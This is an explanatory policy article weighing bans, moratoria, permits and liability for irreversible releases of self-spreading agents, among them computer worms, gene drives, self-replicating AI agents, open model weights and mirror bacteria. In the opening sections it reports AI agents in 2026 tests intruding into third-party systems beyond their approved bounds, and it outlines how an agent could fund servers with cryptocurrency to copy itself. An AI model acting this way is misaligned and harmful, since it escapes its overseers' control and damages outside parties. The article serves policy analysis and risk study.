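# Whether to prohibit the irreversible release of autonomous and self-replicating agents

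## What makes a release irreversible

A release is irreversible if it puts something into a shared network or ecosystem and nobody can later remove it. Possible examples include computer worms, gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a wild population because they are inherited more often than usual), engineered microbes, artificial intelligence (AI) programs that can copy themselves, and the published files of a trained AI model. Most law on dangerous products relies on the power to stop something after allowing it, as when a regulator recalls a faulty car or shuts a polluting plant. Without that power, lawmakers have to decide before the release whether to forbid it, usually with little evidence of harm to go on.

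### Release, escape and the things released

Releasing an agent means putting it, or the means to run it, where its maker no longer controls who or what it reaches. A company releases an AI model when it publishes the model for anyone to download, and a laboratory would release an engineered gene drive if it set free mosquitoes carrying one. An agent escapes when it leaves confinement without its maker intending it to. In biology, the standard worry is that a modified fly will get out of the building. After the first reports of working gene drives in yeast and fruit flies, scientists urged laboratories not to rely on traditional barriers alone, according to *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*.

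Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reports that AI developers disclosed between May and September 2026 that their agents had intruded into a third party's production systems during internal testing, and had reached real companies that a test environment was meant to exclude. Bouke counts any action with an effect outside the approved bounds as an escape. This definition is broader than the one above, since an agent that sends commands to an outside machine has not necessarily moved there. In 20 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, the agent's environment let the out-of-bounds action take effect, so weak containment mattered as well as the agents' behaviour.

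Whether a release can be reversed also depends on the environment it reaches. An open environment is a network or ecosystem shared by many parties, none of whom can shut it down or search all of it. Examples include the internet and the range of a mosquito species that crosses a dozen borders. An office network is not an open environment, because its administrators can shut it down.

An autonomous agent chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, similarly describes an AI agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Any free-living animal is also autonomous in this sense, including a released mosquito that finds its own mates. A self-replicating agent is software or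 an organism, such as a computer worm or a bacterium, that makes working copies of itself, which can then copy themselves. An agent can have one of these properties without the other. A classic computer worm replicates by following a fixed script, and an AI agent that books flights may never copy anything.

### How a worm, a gene drive and an AI agent spread

A US government definition reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Worm* describes a worm as a self-contained program that uses networking mechanisms to spread itself. A running copy tries one network address after another, looking for machines with a particular flaw. It uses the flaw to start its own code on each machine it finds, and the new copy begins its own search. Unlike a virus, a worm needs no host file and no careless click, according to IEEE's *Worm*. Worms consistently exploit flaws that already have a fix, according to IEEE's *Computer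 worms*, so prompt updating removes most of the targets. That defence may not work against a worm with a capable AI model inside it, because the AI could discover new flaws, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

A gene drive increases the chance that offspring inherit it. An animal has two versions of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each offspring, so a gene on only one chromosome normally reaches half of its young. The most studied kind of drive, the CRISPR homing drive, reaches more of them by copying itself onto the partner chromosome. It encodes a cutting enzyme, Cas9, and a guide molecule that steers the enzyme to the matching spot on that chromosome. After Cas9 cuts the ordinary version there, the cell repairs the break using the drive-carrying chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across, as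 *Double-tap gene drive uses iterative genome targeting to help overcome resistance alleles* describes. When this happens in the cells that become eggs and sperm, nearly all the young inherit the drive. *The Spatial Spread and the Persistence of Gene Drives* reports laboratory transmission rates of 99% in yeast, more than 90% in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* and more than 85% in fruit flies. It also reports that artificial drives have so far stayed in laboratories.

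The copying sometimes fails. The cell may instead rejoin the cut ends directly and alter the target sequence. *Germline Cas9 promoters with improved performance for homing gene drive* explains that the guide then no longer recognises the target, so animals with the altered sequence resist the drive. Some scientists have suggested that this resistance might keep an escaped drive from invading a wild population at all, but *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* disputes this.

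*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines an AI agent's self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds) and the program that feeds the model its tasks and carries out its actions. It also needs a machine able to run them, which takes money or stolen access. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent would pay for the machine. The agent earns money through online work and receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet, which is controlled by whoever holds the key and requires no verified human owner. When it has saved enough, it rents a server, installs a copy of itself with ordinary deployment tools, and sets the copy to work earning money.

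An agent could run on a model rented over the internet, but the model's provider could then cut it off. An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a provider, so it matters a great deal who holds the weights. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration (getting out of the developer's systems) and adaptation. If the developer has published the model, the agent no longer has to exfiltrate the weights. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sustaining agent yet existed, though agents have attempted self-replication in controlled evaluations.

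### The reproduction number

Whether any of these things takes hold depends on its reproduction number, R, an idea from the study of epidemics. R is the average number of copies that each copy makes before it is removed. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If R is 3 and nothing checks the growth, one copy leads to 3 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 3^10 = 59,049 in the tenth.

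Suppose that defenders prevent a share p of all new copies. Each copy then produces R × (1 − p) successors, and growth stops only if this number is below 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R. For R = 3, the threshold is two thirds. Preventing 60% of new copies leaves an effective R of 1.2, and the original copy still has about six descendants in the tenth generation. Preventing 70% leaves an effective R of 0.9, and the line tends to die out. For R = 10, defenders would have to prevent more than 90% of new copies.

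Faster removal helps in the same way as prevention. According to Qu and colleagues, a lineage of agents persists if new copies come online faster than existing ones are taken down. If both rates are steady, R is the rate of new copies divided by the rate of takedowns, so doubling the takedown rate halves R.

The same arithmetic explains an odd fact about gene drives, noted in *The Challenges in Developing Efficient and Robust Synthetic Homing Endonuclease Gene Drives*: they can spread even while they put their carriers at a disadvantage. An ordinary gene, when rare, roughly holds its frequency from one generation to the next. A drive that reaches 90% of offspring instead of 50% multiplies by about 1.8. Put 1.8 into the formula and the threshold is 44%, so a rare drive of this kind keeps spreading unless its carriers leave at least 44% fewer offspring than other animals do. (This is a rough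 reckoning that leaves out resistance.)

R depends on the agent's environment as well as the agent. It falls as a worm runs out of machines with the flaw it exploits, and it can be below 1 on average while staying above 1 in a poorly maintained part of the network. The first copy can also be lost by chance before it makes any others. Replication alone therefore does not make an agent irretrievable; that depends on whether defenders can bring R below 1 with the resources they have.

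### Three senses of irreversible

The word "irreversible" is used in different senses. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way and even an afternoon spent on tennis can't be recovered. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) found 91 articles that made substantive use of the idea, about three quarters of which never defined it. Some authors mean that reversal is impossible, as with extinction, and others only that it won't happen on a human timescale. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what undoing them would cost and whether anything could serve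 as a substitute.

A workable legal test is whether a society could undo the release without intolerable sacrifice. Undoing it could mean removing the agent, repairing the damage it does, or reversing the decision to release it, and one of these may be possible when another is not.

Published model weights are the clearest example of an agent that nobody can retrieve. The weights do not replicate themselves, but people can copy them. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot be sure that users will adopt a later fix, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Releasing a model that can do little damage is just as irreversible as releasing a dangerous one, but it may still be a good idea.

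Damage can outlast the agent that caused it. Some gene drives aim to suppress a species, and one that succeeded completely would disappear with its last carrier, but the species would still be gone. Similarly, if a worm erased the only copies of a hospital's records, removing it from every machine would not bring them back. The scale of damage is a separate matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of humanity but allows eventual recovery, and "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Catastrophic harm in this sense can still include permanent losses, such as deaths.

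The lost choice is the least obvious of the three. Sunstein connects it with what economists call option value. When people do not know how bad a loss will be, it is worth giving something up now to keep the power to decide later. US law applies a version of this idea in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action. Courts insist that they do so before making the commitment. A release can remove a choice even if the agent dies out and does little damage. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* warns that one unauthorised release into a wild population could destroy enough trust to delay or preclude later uses of the technology, presumably including some the public would have welcomed. A country that releases a gene drive into a species that crosses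 its borders also makes the choice for its neighbours.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is a delayed oil project, which deprives people of oil they would have had in the meantime. Malaria is a graver example. *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes* describes how researchers hope to control the disease with gene drives, and deaths during a delay are as permanent as an extinction. Still, waiting is the easier mistake to correct, because someone who holds back can usually release later, but a release cannot be withdrawn. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor and act as capabilities grew.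 That may have been right about the models of 2024. But a later restriction would bind only models not yet published, so the policy works only if the warning comes before a dangerous model is released.

### Four legal tools

A ban forbids a whole class of conduct, and nobody can apply for an exception. A moratorium is a ban meant to last until a stated condition is met, such as researchers demonstrating a reliable method of recall. If nobody can say what would satisfy the condition, the moratorium is in effect an indefinite ban. A permit regime also forbids release by default, but an authority may approve a particular release after reviewing the evidence. Liability after the fact lets people release agents but makes them pay for the harm that follows.

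Irreversibility weakens both permits and liability. Much of a permit's force ordinarily comes from the threat of withdrawal, which would require a factory, for example, to close. Withdrawing a permit after a release would not bring the agent back, so all the scrutiny has to come before approval. Liability works only if victims can identify a culprit who is able to pay. Qu and colleagues expect this to become harder as agents copy and modify themselves, because the harmful behaviour may be far from anything the developer designed. They suggest powers to freeze an agent's funds, together with continuing liability for people who materially enabled or profited from its deployment. Such measures could make a developer more careful and could pay for repairable damage, but they would not retrieve the agent.

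There are four positions on how to regulate these agents. The first is to ban their release until somebody has shown that it is safe. The second is to ban making them at all. Its supporters argue that anything that exists may escape, as some biologists argue about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The third is to require permits, with an authority judging each release on its own evidence, so that a gene drive against malaria and a destructive computer worm could be decided separately. The fourth is to add no special prohibition and rely on existing offences, liability and better defences, such as prompt software repairs and well-rehearsed emergency response.

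## The case for banning release until safety is shown

Supporters of a release ban would forbid anyone to release a self-spreading agent into an open environment until its makers had shown that it was safe. They think any doubt should count against release, because nobody can recall an agent that has spread out of reach. Laboratories could still build and study such agents in confinement, and the ban could end if good enough evidence emerged.

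### Weak and strong precaution

This reasoning belongs to a family of rules called the precautionary principle, which permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted one of the best-known versions in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could still decline to act because a measure cost too much, and the principle does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

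The 1998 *Wingspread Statement*, from a meeting of environmentalists convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), went further. It called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm is not serious or irreversible. It also placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public.

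Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the Rio wording weak and the Wingspread wording strong. He thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version, and he devotes his article to criticizing the strong one. He finds an earlier strong version in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

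A release ban applies only where the damage could be serious or irreversible, as in Rio, and it adopts Wingspread's burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to release the agent. It is therefore much narrower than a general rule against risky activities, but within its range it is about as strict as a precautionary rule can be.

Sunstein himself later defended two narrow principles of precaution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) sets out the first, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It holds that regulators who face an irreversible harm, and who lack information about its size and likelihood, should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The second, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

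*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for its second principle. People sometimes underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophe matters. Politicians may delay precautions without justification because the burdens are immediate and the benefits come much later. Finally, risk, where people know the odds, differs from uncertainty, where they don't. Neither principle leads automatically to a ban, because an option's burdens can outweigh its benefits.

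### What waiting is worth

The economics behind the first principle goes back to 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* independently reached similar results. Both papers showed that people who expect to learn more should be slower to make an irreversible choice than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

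Suppose that releasing an agent brings a benefit of 10 now. Later it brings either a further benefit of 50, with probability 0.9, or a loss of 300, with probability 0.1. On average, releasing it now is worth 10 + 45 − 30 = 25, so a regulator who had to choose between release now and no release ever should approve it. If the regulator can instead wait to learn which case holds, and approve release only if the agent is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, because it gives up the first 10 but avoids the loss.

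If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble later but has lost the first 10, so waiting is worth 15. If the regulator could withdraw the agent before the loss occurred, releasing it now would be worth 10 + 45 = 55, which is better than waiting. The argument therefore depends on both irreversibility and learning.

Even fairly poor tests can justify a delay. If tests detect a dangerous agent with probability d and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 15 + 30d, which exceeds the 25 from releasing now when d is more than one third. False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If the tests detect every dangerous agent but also flag more than about 44% of the safe ones, waiting is worth less than releasing now.

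A long delay can also cancel the advantage of waiting. If a released agent would yield 10 in each year before anyone learned whether it was safe, waiting three years would forgo 30, which equals the expected loss that waiting avoids. On these numbers a permanent ban is worth 0, which is worse than releasing the agent at once. The argument therefore supports a moratorium with a research programme, but not a ban that nobody is working to lift.

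The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from confined tests. They can watch a gene drive spread through caged mosquitoes or run an AI agent on a sealed network, but neither test fully reproduces an ecosystem or the internet. If release were the only informative experiment, waiting would be worth 15 and the case for it would fail. The calculation also assumes that nobody else releases the agent in the meantime, so it supports a law binding everyone more strongly than it supports one company's restraint.

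Some people will object to the number 300. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) separates the value of keeping options open from a second idea people have in mind when they call a loss irreversible, that the thing lost was distinctive or even unique. Someone who sees the extinction of a species this way may deny that any quantity of ordinary benefits could make up for it, and so think the example understates the case for waiting.

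### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that weighing costs against benefits is the wrong method when the possible loss is total, which it calls "ruin". A gambler who loses everything can't place any later bets, however good they might have been.

The argument starts with the way small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If each gamble carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of being ruined at least once in n independent gambles is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in ten thousand, which sounds acceptable, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 gambles, 63% after 10,000, and over 99% after 50,000. Anyone who accepts the first gamble because the risk is so small has the same reason to accept every later one until ruin occurs.

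Taleb and colleagues argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is in effect infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero therefore gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Regulators also cannot wait for evidence of harm in the usual way, because the first clear evidence would be the ruin itself. The proposer should therefore have to establish safety with near-certainty. On this view, doubts about the scientific models strengthen the case for caution, because a less reliable model makes an extreme outcome harder to rule out.

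The argument depends heavily on whether harm can spread. Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only where harm could travel through a whole system, and they leave local harm to ordinary risk management. They would therefore not invoke it against small-scale nuclear power, despite the danger of meltdowns, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and which farmers grow over enormous areas. Independent accidents in separate places tend to average out, but if the places are tightly connected, one accident can set off others, and a single event may do more damage than all the rest together. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis. Millions of computers running the same software are connected in a similar way, and so is a mosquito population that interbreeds across a continent.

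The repetition step assumes a different kind of independence, in which each release carries its own separate chance of disaster. But one unknown fact about biology might make all gene drives of a certain design safe or all of them dangerous. After the first such release, later ones would add little risk. People might also learn from each release and halve the risk of the next. If the first release carried a risk of one in ten thousand, the total risk would then never exceed two in ten thousand. Ruin approaches certainty only if releases continue indefinitely and the risk of each one does not fall towards zero. So the argument works better against a standing policy of approving every release that looks safe enough than against any particular release.

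The appeal to infinite harm is weaker. Taken literally, it would forbid any action with the slightest chance of ending the world, which almost every action has. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the ground that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. They also say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^-40 to 10^-30 is not very worrying. But if the harm were infinite, a risk of 10^-30 would be just as intolerable as a risk of one in ten. They are using a probability threshold, which is sensible but still requires somebody to estimate probabilities.

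This argument also conflicts with the previous one. Taleb and colleagues hold that controlled experiments cannot reveal every consequence of an intervention in a complex system, and that only a very long history without harm counts as evidence of safety. They compare relying on a technology's harmless record so far to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. They note that almost 90% of American maize was genetically modified by 2014. Farmers have grown such crops for more than a decade since then without anything resembling ruin, but Taleb and colleagues could consistently reply that this proves little. If neither experiments nor experience can establish safety within a lifetime, a ban "until safety is shown" is permanent, and the option to release later, which justified waiting, has no value. A supporter who relies on both arguments has to say which tests would be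 good enough.

### Who asks for a ban

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an early and influential text in Beijing. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes red lines, or limits that AI must never cross. One would rule out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Another would rule out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

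The scientists placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs for this. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, partly so that officials could curb the distribution of dangerous models. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specified that developers should make this demonstration to their own country's authorities.

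The Beijing wording differs from a release ban because it concerns what a system can do. It would therefore cover a self-copying agent that had never left the laboratory. But it might not cover a deliberate release, since a criminal who releases a replicating agent has, on a plain reading, given it human approval. A law based on this wording would have to specify whose approval counts.

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour). The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI;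 Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic; and Jennifer Doudna, who helped to develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR. As of July, the campaign had reported workshops and expressions of support from politicians, but not the international agreement it wanted.

The organisers offer examples of what governments might prohibit. One is the development and deployment of AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another is the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". A third is the development of any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of it. The cyberoffensive example restricts only release, while the other two also restrict what developers may build.

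The signatures are weaker support for these particular rules than they may appear. The organisers say that the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so signatories have asked for negotiations but have not necessarily approved a ban on self-replication. They also report that the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, came up independently at every workshop they held, but because they convened the workshops, some of that agreement may reflect who attended. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), on one of these meetings, also lists loss of control, but cautions that the specific red lines it contains did not have participants' full consensus. These experts broadly agree on which dangers need a limit, but much less on what the limits should be. Elsewhere, an article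 for the World Economic Forum (2025) also put unauthorised self-replication first among its examples of behaviour that AI systems must not engage in.

Virologists have had a norm against some releases for much longer. Researchers can modify a virus so that it spreads from animal to animal, and some hope to use such viruses to vaccinate wildlife without catching and injecting each animal. According to *Is risky research eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses?*, a news release from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, decades of research had generally led virologists to regard such viruses as too unpredictable to use safely outside contained facilities. Filippa Lentzos and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2022 that this norm was eroding.

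King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022) recounts how Australian researchers in the 1980s looked into self-spreading viruses that would sterilise or kill pests, and how a Spanish project in the 1990s considered using one to protect wild rabbits. Both projects ended, and a 2007 report concluded that nobody could ever completely remove such a virus from the environment and recommended a highly precautionary approach. Interest revived in 2016, and by 2022 the European Union and two American agencies were funding work on self-spreading viruses to immunise wildlife.

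Lentzos and colleagues object that scientists have not even described most species of virus, which makes it hard to see how anyone could target just one of those circulating in wildlife. They also regard as untested the developers' claim that they could give a virus a fixed lifetime. They put the same burden of proof on developers as a release ban would, but they did not demand a ban. Instead, they asked governments to update their regulations and researchers to work out a credible path by which regulators and the public could come to accept such a virus. They complained that the research was going ahead without first establishing evidence of its harms and benefits.

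The developers have partly accepted that burden. *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infections* (Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes a series of commitments, starting with choosing a safer design before any work begins and later including developing the vaccine with the people it would affect. One candidate design puts a gene from the target germ into a virus that already circulates in the animals. *Evolution and containment of transmissible recombinant vector vaccines* explains that mutations deleting the added gene turn the vaccine back into the original virus, so the vaccine might eventually disappear by itself. That result comes from modelling and holds only under certain conditions. *Scanning the Horizon for Environmental Applications of Genetically Modified Viruses*, a review of how regulators might assess such releases, still treats transmissible viruses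 as impossible to retrieve and warns that they may cross borders.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein objects to strong precaution because it offers no guidance, not because it is too cautious. He writes that "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A strong precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates risks of its own. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. An expensive rule makes people poorer, which tends to make them less healthy.

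Sunstein illustrates this with a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100. He cites estimates that every $7 million to $50 million spent on regulation leads to one death by lowering incomes. On those figures, the stricter limit might itself have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. He stresses that the link between spending and deaths is disputed, but the strong principle applies even to disputed risks, so it forbids both the old limit and the new one.

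A ban on gene drives against malaria has the same problem, since the disease would keep killing people while the ban lasted. Sunstein suspects that people overlook such dangers because they feel losses more keenly than forgone benefits and wrongly think of nature as benign.

Taleb and colleagues respond to the common objection that nothing is totally safe, not even crossing the road. They answer that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die, whereas ruin destroys the whole system. They accuse Sunstein of failing to separate local harm from global ruin. If precaution applies only to ruin, it leaves arsenic limits and new medicines to ordinary analysis, and it forbids inaction only if inaction could also bring ruin.

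A ban could sometimes risk ruin too. Supporters of self-spreading vaccines hope to stop viruses from jumping from animals to people, as the one behind COVID-19 may have done. Someone who thinks a future pandemic could ruin humanity will see a risk of ruin both in releasing such vaccines and in banning them. Taleb and colleagues scorn a similar argument about famine, comparing reliance on modified crops to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. Their better point is that hungry people have other remedies, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. That answer works only where a safer remedy exists and people will use it.

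The Wingspread participants had their own partial answer. The last sentence of their declaration, which Sunstein does not quote, requires people applying the principle to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action". Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* lists this examination among the declaration's explicit tenets. The requirement obliges a regulator to look at the risks of a ban, but it includes no rule for choosing when both banning and not banning look dangerous.

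In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrows from John Rawls three conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The condition about gains matters most here. A society loses almost nothing if nobody ever releases a self-replicating program designed to wreck power grids, so caution is easy to justify. But it could lose a great deal by forgoing a gene drive that would end malaria, so Gardiner's principle does not settle that case.

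Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat. Any version of the principle has to state how much harm triggers it, how much evidence of that harm it needs, and what precaution follows. It must also be consistent, meaning that it can't forbid the precaution it recommends. For example, a version that bans a gene drive because ecological harm is theoretically possible would also forbid the ban, since the ban could theoretically lead to deaths that the drive would have prevented. The regulator has to raise the standard of evidence until only the harm from release or the harm from the ban meets it. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the less costly.

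Sunstein could accept much of this, since he already allows that even strong precaution needs some threshold of scientific plausibility. He objects that advocates set the threshold so low that almost anything passes. Requiring real evidence and proportionate measures therefore answers the charge of paralysis, but it makes the advocates' position less simple. A ban on releasing destructive self-replicating software easily passes Steel's test, because the mechanism of harm is well understood and the ban endangers hardly anyone. A ban on releasing any self-spreading organism probably fails, at least where a disease is killing people and such an organism has a good chance of stopping it. The ban's drafters could exempt releases with large and well-supported benefits, but somebody would then have to judge each request, and the ban would begin to work like a permit system.

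## The case for banning the making of such agents

Some people think a ban on release would come too late, because once an agent exists, a leak, a theft or one person who rejects the rule is enough to release it. They would therefore ban making such agents. A ban on making them would also stop most of the confined research that a release ban allows, including research that might show an agent to be safe.

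### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on confinement sometimes failing, and it does. Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a British research site in 2007, and AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026. Small chances of failure add up, as in the ruin argument. If ten laboratories hold a dangerous microbe and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over 20 years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With only one laboratory, it would be 18%. But cutting the annual risk at all ten laboratories to 0.1% would also lower the chance to 18%, so better containment is a serious alternative where it is achievable. A leak also does lasting damage only if the agent can survive outside, and many laboratory organisms can't.

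A release ban works only if everyone who holds the agent keeps obeying it. If 20 groups decide independently whether releasing it would do good, the most optimistic group determines the outcome, even if the other 19 are right to hold back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A ban on making the agent has the same weakness, since a single group could decide to build it. It therefore improves on a release ban only if building the agent is much harder than releasing it, and if the people able to build it are few enough for governments to find. These conditions tend to become harder to meet as methods get cheaper.

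Supporters also assume that the world would lose little by never having the agent. That isn't true of a gene drive against malaria, which could save lives only if someone built it. When an agent has large benefits, a ban gives up more and is also harder to maintain, because companies and countries have a reason to defy it.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria come closest to meeting all these conditions. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. The amino acids that make up natural proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

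Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. The earth's long record of surviving natural variations, which reassures Taleb and colleagues about some risks, therefore gives no reassurance about mirror bacteria. Because nature will not make them, a ban on making them would give complete protection if everyone obeyed it.

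Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because living things rely heavily on molecular shape to recognise and attack bacteria. Immune cells carry receptors that fit molecules common on natural bacteria but would fit the mirror versions badly. Later stages of the immune response would probably suffer too. To help it make antibodies, the body cuts a microbe's proteins into fragments and displays them to other immune cells, but the enzymes that do the cutting mostly can't cut mirror proteins. Viruses that prey on bacteria would also struggle, because they rely on the bacterium's machinery to read their genes, and mirror machinery could not read genes of the natural handedness. An amoeba might swallow a mirror bacterium but be unable to digest it.

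A mirror bacterium with so few enemies could keep its reproduction number above 1 even if it grew slowly. The main reason to doubt this is that it might not find enough food. Most natural sugars and amino acids would have the wrong handedness for its enzymes, so it would have to live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, unless its makers engineered it to use others.

Doctors would have few treatments. According to WHO, only a handful of antibiotics would be likely to work, those that have no handedness or contain both the left- and right-handed forms. Researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but making and distributing them quickly would be very hard. Protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible.

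### From a warning to a proposed moratorium

Scientists had discussed these dangers informally for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until December 2024, when 38 researchers in nine countries published an article in *Science* and a long technical report. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. The group concluded that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

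The group wanted more than a release ban because someone might undo an organism's biocontainment. For example, a laboratory might design a mirror bacterium that needs a nutrient found only there, but anyone who obtained the organism, or the instructions for making it, could try to engineer that dependence away.

Other bodies repeated the warning in texts that are not binding. In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California, 50 years after a famous conference there on the safety of genetic engineering, and a statement from the meeting urged people not to create mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee later recommended a moratorium. In questions and answers published in February 2026, WHO estimated that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and called this a chance to deal with the risks in advance. It reported the *Science* group's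 recommendation and pointed governments to its existing guidance on risky research, but did not itself demand a moratorium.

Supporters of a ban oppose making mirror cells that can reproduce, but they mostly defend mirror molecules, which can't. Enzymes break mirror molecules down slowly and the immune system tends not to detect them, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. The same properties would make a mirror bacterium dangerous. WHO says mirror molecules are not a focus of concern, though they may carry some risk. It sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity. Mirror bacteria could produce mirror molecules, but better chemical synthesis could probably supply enough for medicine without them.

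The harder dispute is over the intermediate steps towards a living mirror cell, especially making a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs more cheaply. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists think this step should not be taken. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who has built mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism remains a distant prospect and that fear of one should not stop molecular research. The case for a ban is weaker here because a mirror ribosome in a test tube can't reproduce and has a plausible medical use. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the remaining steps to a cell would be easy to take and hard to police.

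Critics of the campaign call the hazard speculative, and in one sense it has to be, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. The evidence consists of experiments on mirror molecules and comparisons with known cases, such as people whose immune systems lack a particular defence. But researchers can learn more without building a mirror cell, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or testing whether an amoeba's enzymes digest mirror proteins. If the experiments showed that ordinary defences work well against mirror molecules, scientists could reconsider under the *Science* group's condition.

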